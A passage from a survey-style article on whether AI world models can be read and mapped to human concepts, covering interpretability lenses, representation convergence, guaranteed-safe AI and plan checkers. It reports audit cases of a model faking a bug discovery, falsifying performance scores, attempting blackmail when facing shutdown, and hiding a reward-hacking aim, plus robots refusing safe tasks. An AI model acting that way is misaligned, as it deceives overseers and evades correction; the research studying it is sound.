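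This encourages the first model to include whatever is in the activation, even if no human would have thought to ask about it. But an accurate reconstruction shows only that the second model could use the text. The two models might develop private meanings for some words, like the hidden codes that could defeat the split predictor in ARC's contest. The abstract reports that the explanations read as plausible and grew more informative during training, but plausibility is weak evidence here because a human simulator's answers are plausible by design.

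*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona within the model being studied to act as the reporter. The persona can use the model's internal states directly, so there is no separate decoder. This might help if models explain their own computations better than other models do, as some earlier work found.

### Hidden facts with ordinary names

In all of these tests, the hidden fact has a simple human description: a correct sum, a secret word, somebody's favourite food or an object named Diamond in the code. The target models also learned from human writing, so they had probably met most of these concepts before the experiment. A reporter has to find the right representation and keep using it when the evidence is misleading, but it seldom has to build a human concept out of parts that don't resemble one.

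The experiments therefore mainly test honesty and generalisation. If the model already has a convenient representation of the truth, the direct translator is easy to learn, and ARC's worry about its complexity hardly arises. A probe that recovers 75% of the gap on Bob's questions might recover much less when the truth is spread across thousands of unfamiliar variables.

Activation oracles can at least express a wide range of ideas, but their training has the same limitation, because every example has a correct answer in ordinary language. The oracle therefore doesn't learn how to respond when an activation represents something that English has no words for, and it would probably name the nearest familiar thing.

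An experiment on real mismatch would have to control how far the model's ontology is from ours while keeping everything else the same. It could use a simulated vault:

1. Train one predictor on lists of objects and their positions. Train another on the same scenes described as a sum of waves, so that every object is spread over all the numbers. Neither predictor sees any human text.
2. Check that they predict the camera footage equally well, including after tampering.
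3. Fit a reporter to each with true labels from every kind of scene. If a reporter can't find the diamond even then, the predictor may not represent it in a usable form, and the comparison would be unfair.
4. Fit new reporters using only the labels that a person watching the camera could give.
5. Test them on thefts that the camera misses.

Suppose the new reporters catch 90 of 100 hidden thefts with the first predictor and 55 with the second (illustrative figures). Both had the same labels and the same misleading camera, so the difference would measure how much the mismatch reduced detection. The researchers would also have to look inside the second predictor in case it had learned to turn the waves back into objects, which would be some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

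They could then train the second predictor further to see whether its reporter still worked, and use a planner to search for thefts the reporter missed.

Parts of this experiment already exist, but neither Othello-GPT nor the Python vault combines a hidden fact with a model whose concepts are foreign to the people asking about it. Othello-GPT had a real mismatch between its concepts and human ones, but no hidden facts. The Python vault had hidden thefts, but the model could read the word "Diamond" in the code.

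## Studies of large general-purpose models: whether their concepts match ours and can be read

Language models learn from human writing, so there is some reason to hope that they already divide the world into people, diamonds and thefts as we do. Researchers have looked for evidence of this by comparing separately trained models. They have also developed ways to list the concepts active inside a single model.

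### Agreement between separately trained models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they represent the same data more similarly, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested this by measuring whether models place similar items close together, and took agreement between models as a sign that they approximate the structure of the world behind the data.

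The individual activations of two models have no common meaning, so researchers compare patterns. One measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, works like this:

1. Collect pictures with captions. Run one model on the pictures and the other on the captions.
2. For each picture, list the *k* pictures whose activations are closest to its own. Do the same for each caption.
3. Work out what share of each picture's neighbours match its caption's neighbours, and average over all the pairs.

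Two unrelated models score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* is the number of pairs. With ten neighbours and 1,000 pairs, that is about 1%. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all items at once.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger models can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. The first is width, the number of activations in a layer. By a rough calculation, two equally wide models whose activations are pure noise have a CKA (a common similarity score) of about *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the width and *n* is the number of items compared. With 1,000 items, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,000 and 0.8 at a width of 4,000. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every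 layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the score each time. They counted a real score only if it was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures. Models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, even between pictures and text, but not in the distances between them.

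Whether models are converging globally is still disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for the choice of the best match among many layers can itself remove the trend, so models may be converging globally after all. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

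If two models' spaces have nearly the same shape, an algorithm might line them up without knowing which points correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) does this for text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to represent documents. Its method translates one model's vectors into another's without any paired examples. However, both models learned from human text, and someone would still have to connect either of them to a person's concepts.

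Agreement about neighbours also isn't enough for the vault, since two models could agree about every scene's neighbours and both place a hidden theft among the safe diamonds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that similarity between models doesn't settle what a representation is about. Two models may share a state that is active for diamonds, but comparing the models won't show whether that state represents "diamond" or "diamond or convincing fake".

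### Concepts we have no words for

The case for optimism is that a system can hardly predict what people write without keeping track of what they write about. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers the possibility that learning a language means learning the ontology its words express. In a small example, *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method* (Rothenfusser and Blando, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini place musical genres on eight scales taken from Spotify's audio data. The placements stayed consistent across 47 wordings of the question and matched real recordings well. But the researchers chose the scales and used only the model's answers, so the model may represent music quite differently internally.

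Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts. They propose inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that people want to teach machines. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. Such a word can be useful for control even if the user doesn't know exactly what it means to the model, but a user checking a plan would need to know that meaning.

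How much this matters may depend on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that everyday concepts such as "dog" or "table" will stay close to ours as AI improves, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. It predicts that theoretical concepts will diverge, since people keep replacing their own physical theories with better ones. It also predicts that an AI will invent concepts for particular activities, as people invented "pawn" for chess. The essay gives no measurements, but if it is right, a mapping might let us identify the person a plan would hurt but not explain how the plan leads to the injury, which would still be enough to reject the plan.

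*Constituting What Counts* also argues that human and AI pictures of the world don't automatically align. It proposes an interface in which people decide what lasting things exist and the machine infers the events that involve them. This would work better for tasks about a listed object, such as a diamond on a pedestal, than for side effects on things nobody had listed.

### Sparse features

To search for concepts that nobody chose in advance, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions in a model's activations. These directions are called features. It rewrites an activation **h** as a sum of a few of them:

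**h** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a direction of length 1, and each *f* is the strength of that feature, which is usually zero and never negative. In a common version, training minimises

|**h** − Σ *fᵢ***d***ᵢ*|² + λ Σ *fᵢ*.

The first term penalises lost information, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. A person or another language model then labels each feature from the texts where that feature is strongest.

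The sum never reproduces the activation exactly, and no feature describes the remainder, which the model still uses. The features also depend on how long the list is. A longer list may split "diamond" into diamonds in rings, diamonds in drills and diamonds on playing cards, so there is no fixed set of features that we could call the model's ontology.

The penalty itself can make labels misleading. Suppose a model represents "diamond" and "stolen" as perpendicular directions, and a stolen diamond as their sum. Two features of strength 1 rebuild that sum with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2 and rebuilds it equally well with a penalty of about 1.41λ. If stolen diamonds are common enough in the training data, training will favour a separate feature for them. The feature labelled "stolen" may then respond to stolen cars and paintings but not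 to stolen diamonds, which are what the owner cares about. Checking the label against the feature's strongest examples would not reveal this gap.

### A readable space made of words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a cheaper route with Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word, so the labels come with the directions. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

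1. Run the model on ordinary text and work out how a tiny change to an activation **h** at one layer would change the final layer, both at the same position and at all later ones.
2. Average these effects over many positions and 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix **J** for that layer.
3. To read a new activation, calculate **Jh** and apply the model's usual output step, which gives every token a score.

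The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation would make the model more likely, on average, to output now or later, though the model may not output them in a particular case. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether the model was using this representation, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with a hidden step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, so the model was apparently computing the answer from the hidden step. This makes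 it less likely that the swaps worked just because the "spider" direction already contains some "8".

The lens picks directions by their effect on words, so their effect on words is not surprising. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also represented each hidden step without the lens, by averaging activations over different texts that implied the step. They then split each representation into a part that 25 lens directions could express and a remainder. The table gives results for 90 questions.

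| Part swapped | Share of the representation's variance | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Readable part | Roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | The rest | 28% |
| Remainder, with the readable part held fixed | The rest | 6% |

The small readable part had most of the influence on these questions. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to the brain's global workspace, which, in one neuroscientific theory, makes selected information available to many processes at once. The readings would be just as useful if that comparison were wrong.

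### What lies outside the readable space

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 lens directions are active, and many overlap in meaning. When the model processes a list of unrelated words, only about six stay readable at a time. Together, the active directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explain. Variance measures the size of a signal, not how much the model relies on it, so this figure doesn't imply that 90% of the computation is unreadable. The lens also shows little in the first third of the layers, perhaps because it can't decode them.

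Gurnee and colleagues learned more about what the lens misses by testing different tasks on the same text. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions that represent numbers didn't move the break. When someone asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer.

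The line length is like the flood that Mickey's broom predicted but did not score. A consequence that an AI handles automatically, or has no use for, might never become readable on its own. Asking a question can bring information into the readable space, which is encouraging, but the user has to think of the question, and the model might respond by representing what people would believe.

The vocabulary limits the lens too. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, can appear only as two separate words. A user who saw "robot", "person" and "hurt" in a list also couldn't tell who had hurt whom.

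Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found an example of how the lens's results depend on a model's vocabulary. He tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model with many Chinese tokens, and describes the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Single tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences. In a preliminary result, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often when he and two students pushed its activations away from these tokens. Nanda suspects that models with English vocabularies have similar concepts that the lens can't show because no single token expresses them.

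### What developers have found by looking inside

Anthropic examines its models for signs of deception before release, and Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to several transcripts from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens as the model wrote "add", before its text mentioned deception. In another, "manipulation" appeared while the model was writing false figures into a file of performance scores.

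The lens also helped explain a case from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document describing that model's tests. An auditor had given the model invented search results, and the model ignored them without saying why. The lens showed the words "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model took the results for an attack.

These readings are the kind of warning a user checking a plan would want. But they come from selected cases, so they don't show how often the same words appear when nothing is wrong.

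In a more controlled case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was placed in an invented office, where it learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test. Nanda is less sure, because the edit may only have stopped the model from writing those words, which would affect everything it wrote next.

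Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward system and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readable space at the start of its answers, even on unrelated questions, but never in an ordinary version of the model. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, a simpler method that applies the output step without **J**. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the readable space is enough to rule out a harmful plan. A model that had practised a misbehaviour long enough might carry it out automatically, as it does with line breaks.

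### How far outsiders have checked the readings

Nanda built his own lens for Qwen from 25 short texts. His results for translation and spotting typos agreed with Anthropic's, and he considers the main claim established. His experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with a hidden step, swapping in the new answer worked better than swapping the step, so those tests don't show that Qwen was reasoning through the step. He expects the lens to help suggest explanations, but also to give many false alarms.

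*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on another model, Minerva-7B. At every depth, the Jacobian lens found slightly more of the words that the model encoded but did not output, and its largest lead was 25 to 21. The paper's causal experiments used only 25 prompts, 18 of them of one type.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether readings taken just before a model's response predict that it will output a particular marker, so the readings' accuracy can be checked against a known answer. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance.

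| Test set | Anthropic's readout | Longer list of words |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |

The median AUROC rises from 0.531 to 0.717 with the longer list. So the readings contain useful information, but how much a user gets depends on which words she looks for. An AUROC of 0.717 is still far too low to rely on before approving an irreversible action.

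An investigator can also get good results from the questions they ask a model instead of from looking inside it. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by training language models to follow known decision rules. An agent sees ten examples of a model's behaviour and must predict its other decisions, with or without the output of tools that read the model's internals. Most of these tools did not help the agent predict the decisions.

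The Jacobian lens may also exaggerate how special its directions are. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) shows that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow strongly and have consistent effects at different positions, so it could miss a concept whose effects vary with the context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the useful signal comes from a small share of position pairs, and proposes leaving out the rest as noise.

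### Whether the readings survive further training

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fits a lens to the original model and uses that same lens on several versions of it. The paper counts how often the lens shows words related to falsity while each version repeats a false statement.

The original model shows these words for false claims. So does a version trained further on documents asserting one false claim, except for that claim. The lens seems to still work after this training, since it detects other falsehoods. The missing signal could mean that the model now represents the trained claim as true, or that it still represents it as false in a form the lens can't detect. A probe fitted with true labels might distinguish the two.

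More training changes what enters the readable space and when. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave both versions a message from someone who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. While the assistant was still processing the message, its readable space contained "unsafe" and "dangerous", whereas the earlier model's contained "pain" and "feels". An engineer who had worked out where to look in the earlier model would have to check again after the training.

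Developers can also change these contents deliberately. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for them. On a test of whether it would admit to faking a bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked for a reflection during the test. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more common in the lens, and removing their directions raised the score back to 0.22. The words reflected a real change in behaviour in this case, but if developers rewarded a model for readings that looked good, it might learn to produce the words without the behaviour.

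Training that relies less on language could have a bigger effect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude's readable space may consist of words because words are all the model can produce. They predict that a model able to generate images might develop a visual part. A robot's AI produces movements, so its intermediate steps would be less likely to stay close to language. Nanda expects that language models trained heavily to reason in vectors instead of text may also drift away from human words.

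Studies of convergence offer little guidance here because most have compared models of text and still images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes models that predict the results of actions as largely unexplored. The unexplained patterns in AlphaZero, which learned by playing, are a reason for caution.

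## Systems built around a readable world model, and how they check a plan

Engineers can make an AI's predictions readable by building its world model from human concepts, such as "person", "floor" and "wet", instead of starting with a network that has already formed its own. Little or no mapping is then needed. However, it is difficult to make such a model accurate enough and to prevent a planner from exploiting whatever the model leaves out.

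### From a proposed plan to a decision

Whether people build the world model themselves or decode a trained one, they can check a plan in the same five steps:

1. A planner proposes a sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the possible outcomes, with a probability for each.
3. An ontology mapping translates each outcome into statements such as "the cauldron is full" and "the floor is wet". If engineers built the model out of such statements, this step only looks them up.
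4. A program or a person compares the statements with a safety specification, which states precisely, in human terms, which outcomes are acceptable.
5. The system accepts the plan if it meets the specification even after allowing for errors. If the plan clearly breaks the specification, the system rejects it and can send the planner the reason. If a fact is missing or the margin is too small, it asks a person.

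Allowing for errors in step 5 takes some arithmetic. Suppose Mickey's specification is that the chance of a wet floor must be at most 2%, and the broom proposes to stop after the usual number of buckets. Suppose also that (all the figures are illustrative):

- The mapping reports a wet floor in 0.1% of the predicted outcomes.
- In a further 0.5%, the predicted floor is wet but the mapping misses it.
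- The predictions differ from reality by at most 1% in total variation, which means that no event's true probability is more than one percentage point from its predicted probability.

In the model, the chance of a wet floor is then at most 0.1% + 0.5% = 0.6%, and the true chance is at most 1.6%, so the system can accept the plan. If Mickey's limit were 1%, the system would have to ask him, even though the mapping indicated water in only one outcome in 1,000.

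Most of the 1.6% comes from the world model, so a better mapping would not help much. Even if a perfect mapping found no water, the bound would still be 1%. A 1% bound is far too high for worse outcomes. Mickey gave a death a score of −1,000,000, so a 1% chance of one would lower the average score by 10,000 points. He would need a much tighter bound on the model's error about deaths, even if he tolerated larger errors about puddles.

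The three figures are also hard to obtain. The first can come from simulation, although ten wet floors in 10,000 simulated runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. To estimate the second, testers need cases where they know what the model represents without relying on the mapping. For the third, they need to compare the model with reality under the conditions the plan would create, before anyone carries out the plan.

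### What search does to an average

The 1.6% applies to a plan only if the error figures hold for that particular plan. Error figures averaged over many plans are much weaker. A mapping that misses a wet floor in 0.5% of outcomes on average might make no mistakes on 199 plans and miss the wet floor in every outcome of the 200th.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful but passes the check, and the rest are safe. A planner that tries 10,000 plans will find about ten harmful ones, but whether it chooses one depends on how the plans score. If harmful plans score no better than safe ones, the best-scoring plan is harmful only one time in 1,000. If every harmful plan scores better than every safe one, the planner will choose a harmful plan whenever it finds one.

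Between these extremes, a longer search is more likely to select a harmful plan. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and harmful plans score two standard deviations higher on average. The highest-scoring plan is then harmful about 30% of the time in a search of 10,000 plans and about 80% of the time in a search of a million, even though the share of harmful plans is the same in both.

Harmful plans may well score higher, because ignoring a side effect often makes a job easier. Errors in the world model can also raise a harmful plan's score. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle it can no longer see, predicts a clear path, and chooses that path.

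The error therefore has to be small for every plan the planner might choose, and one group of designs is meant to prove that it is.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of systems that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification. The AI that makes the plans can remain unreadable as long as people understand the separate world model used to check those plans.

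The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Nothing explicit |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its outputs |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect | Whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists already trust |
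| 3 | One or more models of cause and effect | Everything, since human experts have audited them fully |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it simplifies the laws of physics correctly | The model and the proof |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | The specification |

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers. For anything as complicated as an economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to do much of the modeling. For example, a language model could write a program that simulates the system, with ordinary variable names so that experts could check it. The researchers think the main challenge would be making such programs predict accurately.

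Specifications have a similar ranking. At the lower levels, a black-box AI interprets instructions written in English, or engineers write formal rules for a few simple properties. At a middle level, the rule is written in logic, but a neural network decides whether a physical state counts as "injured", for example. That network is an ontology mapping and needs the same tests as any other such mapping. At the top, the specification covers everything people might want in every context.

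Dalrymple and colleagues describe eleven levels of verifier, ranging from informal testing to a proof short enough for people to read, and consider only the top three strong enough. At the lowest of these three, testing has covered a known share of the possible cases. At the two higher levels, the verifier proves an upper limit on the chance of failure. This proof covers the plans that a clever search would find as well as typical ones, but it is only as reliable as the world model.

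Small errors in the model also add up over a long plan. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.001%.

The paper's near-term examples are modest, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Another example, a household robot, is further off. Its specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", so somebody would still have to define harm.

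### ARIA's change of course

The best-known attempt to build such tools is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple was its first director. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper would combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs, and teams would use it to manage systems such as energy networks and clinical trials.

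The programme has since changed direction. Its present director, Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis from May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for machine learning has moved to open-source tools for modelling and verification. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, though the first-round projects will finish. The new applications focus on cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

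Ammann's two reasons are that AI progressed faster than ARIA expected and that international agreement on a gatekeeper became less likely. ARIA adds that developers have made high-risk AI openly available, which it had hoped might not happen. These reasons concern timing and politics, so they don't show that the design fails. But the programme is now less likely to show whether a gatekeeper can check plans in the physical world.

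Software is an easier place to start, because programmers have already defined the things and states it deals with. For example, someone can specify who may read a file without first finding the concept of a file in a learned model. Researchers can also build on an earlier American programme, in which formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

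The new thesis keeps several ideas that matter for checking plans:

- A specification can limit the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. If Mickey's leaking roof gives him a 3% chance of a wet floor on any night, a flat limit of 2% would block every plan, including leaving the broom in its cupboard. He could instead require that the plan add no more than half a percentage point.
- A monitor can compare what happens with what the model predicted, and raise an alarm if they disagree. This could stop a bad plan partway, but it comes too late for a mistake that nobody can undo.
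- As AI takes over the proofs, people have to concentrate on checking the specification and the assumptions. Ammann wants tools that help by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### Scientist AI

Another approach keeps the AI that understands the world separate from any AI that acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a design called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. The paper suggests using it to help with scientific research, to help build even smarter AI safely, and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the chance of harm is too high. The guardrail would carry out steps 2 to 4 of the plan check.

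Bengio's approach learns many theories that fit the data and assigns each a probability, instead of relying on the single best theory. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and predicts a 0.1% chance that a plan will cause harm, while another has a probability of 0.1 and predicts a 20% chance. A system that used only the best theory would report 0.1%. The average weighted by probability is about 2.1%, and a cautious user might also want to know about the 20% prediction before approving the plan.

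Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making these theories readable by favouring those that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little error. This approach has the same weakness as natural language autoencoders, because both translation steps might use some words in a sense that human readers don't know.

Scientist AI is also meant to avoid influencing the events it predicts. Suppose an AI forecasts bank failures and is rewarded in training for accuracy after people have read its forecasts. A forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank and so come true, and the AI would be rewarded for it. The paper proposes training the AI on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, or asking it only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

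The paper proposes a design but doesn't report results from a working system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the design.

### A world model without an agent

In 2023, Ruthenis argued for reading only an AI's world model, because people who found the concept they wanted in it could then retrain the AI to pursue that concept, or discard everything except the world model and attach a new planner. He expected the model to be readable because many parts of an AI have to use it, so it should store its concepts in a consistent format. Anyone who worked out that format could then read the whole model at once.

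He acknowledged some evidence against this. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers to questions about the tower reflected the edit, but its text about Rome didn't mention the tower. If the model kept all its facts about Rome in one place, the edit should have changed its text about Rome too.

Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes building a readable world model, with no agent attached, by compression, which means finding the shortest program that reproduces a large and varied collection of data. If, for example, the same table appears in 1,000 scenes and takes 5,000 bits to describe, describing it afresh each time takes 5 million bits. Describing it once and using a 20-bit label for it in each scene takes 25,000. A good compressor therefore has to separate out the things that recur, and these may be the things that people have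 concepts for.

To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure the program's length in a language that people understand, such as Python. The compressor might still define a new language inside Python if Python is inconvenient for describing the world. He argues that the shortest way to define one is with a chain of simple definitions, each using only terms defined earlier. People could follow the chain as a student works through a physics textbook. He doesn't expect the compressor to use a neural network, because listing every parameter would take too much space.

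However, a short program can contain a network without listing its parameters. It can train the network on the data it has already unpacked, then use the network's predictions to unpack the rest. The program would be written in plain Python, but most of its knowledge would be in a network that nobody could read. Ruthenis could reply that an optimal compressor would find something shorter still if the world has as much simple structure as he believes, but a practical compressor might only find the program that trains a network.

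Ruthenis divides the work into three problems:

- **Learning abstractions:** Work out how low-level parts, such as cells, make up a higher-level thing, such as a person. This draws on Wentworth and Lorell's research on natural latents, and he considers the theory well developed.
- **Recognising them again:** Find the same thing when it appears in different data, as when a person walks from one camera's view into another's. He had a clear idea of this problem but had not yet formalised it.
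- **Assembling the data:** Divide raw data into comparable samples. This is circular, because learning abstractions requires comparable samples, and finding those samples requires some abstractions. He had only preliminary ideas for a solution.

He thought, optimistically, that the whole agenda might take three to five years. He also warned that a process powerful enough to produce such a model might itself be dangerous.

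### A kitchen robot and its logic tutor

Some smaller systems with readable world models already work. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model that plans household tasks with a logical ontology of kitchen hazards. A language model drafted the ontology's rules from safety documents, citing the sentences it used, and a human expert approved or corrected each rule. This process produced 92 rules in two days.

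Before the robot acts, a reasoning program checks the plan against the rules and a list of facts about the scene. It returns one of three verdicts:

- If the plan is safe, the robot may carry it out.
- If it is unsafe, the planner receives an explanation, such as that the microwave is on and the pot inside is metal, which could cause sparks. It then tries to repair the plan.
- If a necessary fact is unknown, the system asks the user.

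The third verdict depends on how the ontology handles missing facts. If a pot has no recorded material, this ontology treats the material as unknown. Many planning programs instead treat any unlisted fact as false, so they would classify the pot as not metal.

The table compares the full system with simpler versions in simulated kitchens.

| System | Hazardous actions | Goals met | Safe tasks refused |
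|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Language model with the rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| Logic check that rejects without explaining | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Logic check that explains | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

The explanations let the planner repair more plans instead of giving up, but the full system still refused about a fifth of the safe tasks. It also failed to refuse 12.1% of the tasks the researchers considered inherently unsafe, although by their measure its plans contained no hazardous actions.

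These results come from scenes whose facts people had verified by hand, so they measure the reasoning but not the mapping. Wu and colleagues evaluated the mapping separately. Their method for turning pictures into facts was 76.3% accurate on 30 scenes, compared with 35.8% for a more conventional method. As a rough illustration, if each fact had a 76.3% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a plan that relied on five facts would have all five right only 26% of the time.

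Wu and colleagues also added errors to the facts, such as an object listed as both plastic and metal. The system detected the problem every time and asked for help. But contradictions are the easiest errors to detect. If the mapping recorded a metal pot only as plastic, the facts would be consistent and the plan would pass. Wu and colleagues describe the link between what the robot sees and the ontology's symbols as brittle, and warn that overlooking a real hazard, such as a bottle of chemicals, would leave the logic unable to account for it.

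*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang et al., 2026) uses a similar division of labour to repair faults in simulated factories. A language model suggests what has gone wrong, and a symbolic program marks each supporting condition as true, false or unknown. A repair that depends on a diagnosis can go ahead only once every condition of that diagnosis is confirmed. The system fixed 78.6% of the faults in small factories, 83.3% in medium ones and 90.0% in large ones. It made about two wrong repairs per case, while its strongest rival made between 6 and 18. Unlike the kitchen system, it can allow an action when a reading is merely missing, which is more suitable when the machine can be replaced than when the plan can't be undone.

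### A robot's predictions as a list of facts

The kitchen system reasons with hand-written rules. *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) adds an ontology to a learned world model that predicts what a robot will see after it acts. The original model scored each predicted outcome but couldn't show which condition had failed. The new version turns a predicted or simulated state into facts and compares them with the facts the task requires. If the plate ends up beside the stove instead of in front of it, the system records that the "in front of" relation is missing, which can indicate what kind of correction to try.

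The tests were all in simulation. In a maze task, the version with the ontology finished closer to the goal on average (0.61 against 0.91), but both versions succeeded in 94% of 50 trials.

In a test on ten object-handling tasks, Wang and colleagues replayed short pieces of recorded demonstrations and tried to correct those that failed. The corrections fixed 142 of 261 failures, raising the success rate from about 87% to 94%. But the system made each correction by changing the simulator's state directly, as if someone had picked up a plate and put it in the right place, so no robot had to carry out the movement. The test samples also overlapped with those used to prepare the training labels. On a larger set of tasks, the complete system succeeded on 8,526 of 10,030. The researchers didn't measure how much the ontology contributed to any of these results.

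The maze test is the most relevant to plan checking because its facts came from the model's predictions. In the object-handling test, they came from the simulator, which already records where everything is. In both tests, the system compared only the facts that the task required. If the robot put the plate in the right place but knocked a glass off the counter, the comparison would not include the glass.

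### Facts outside the model

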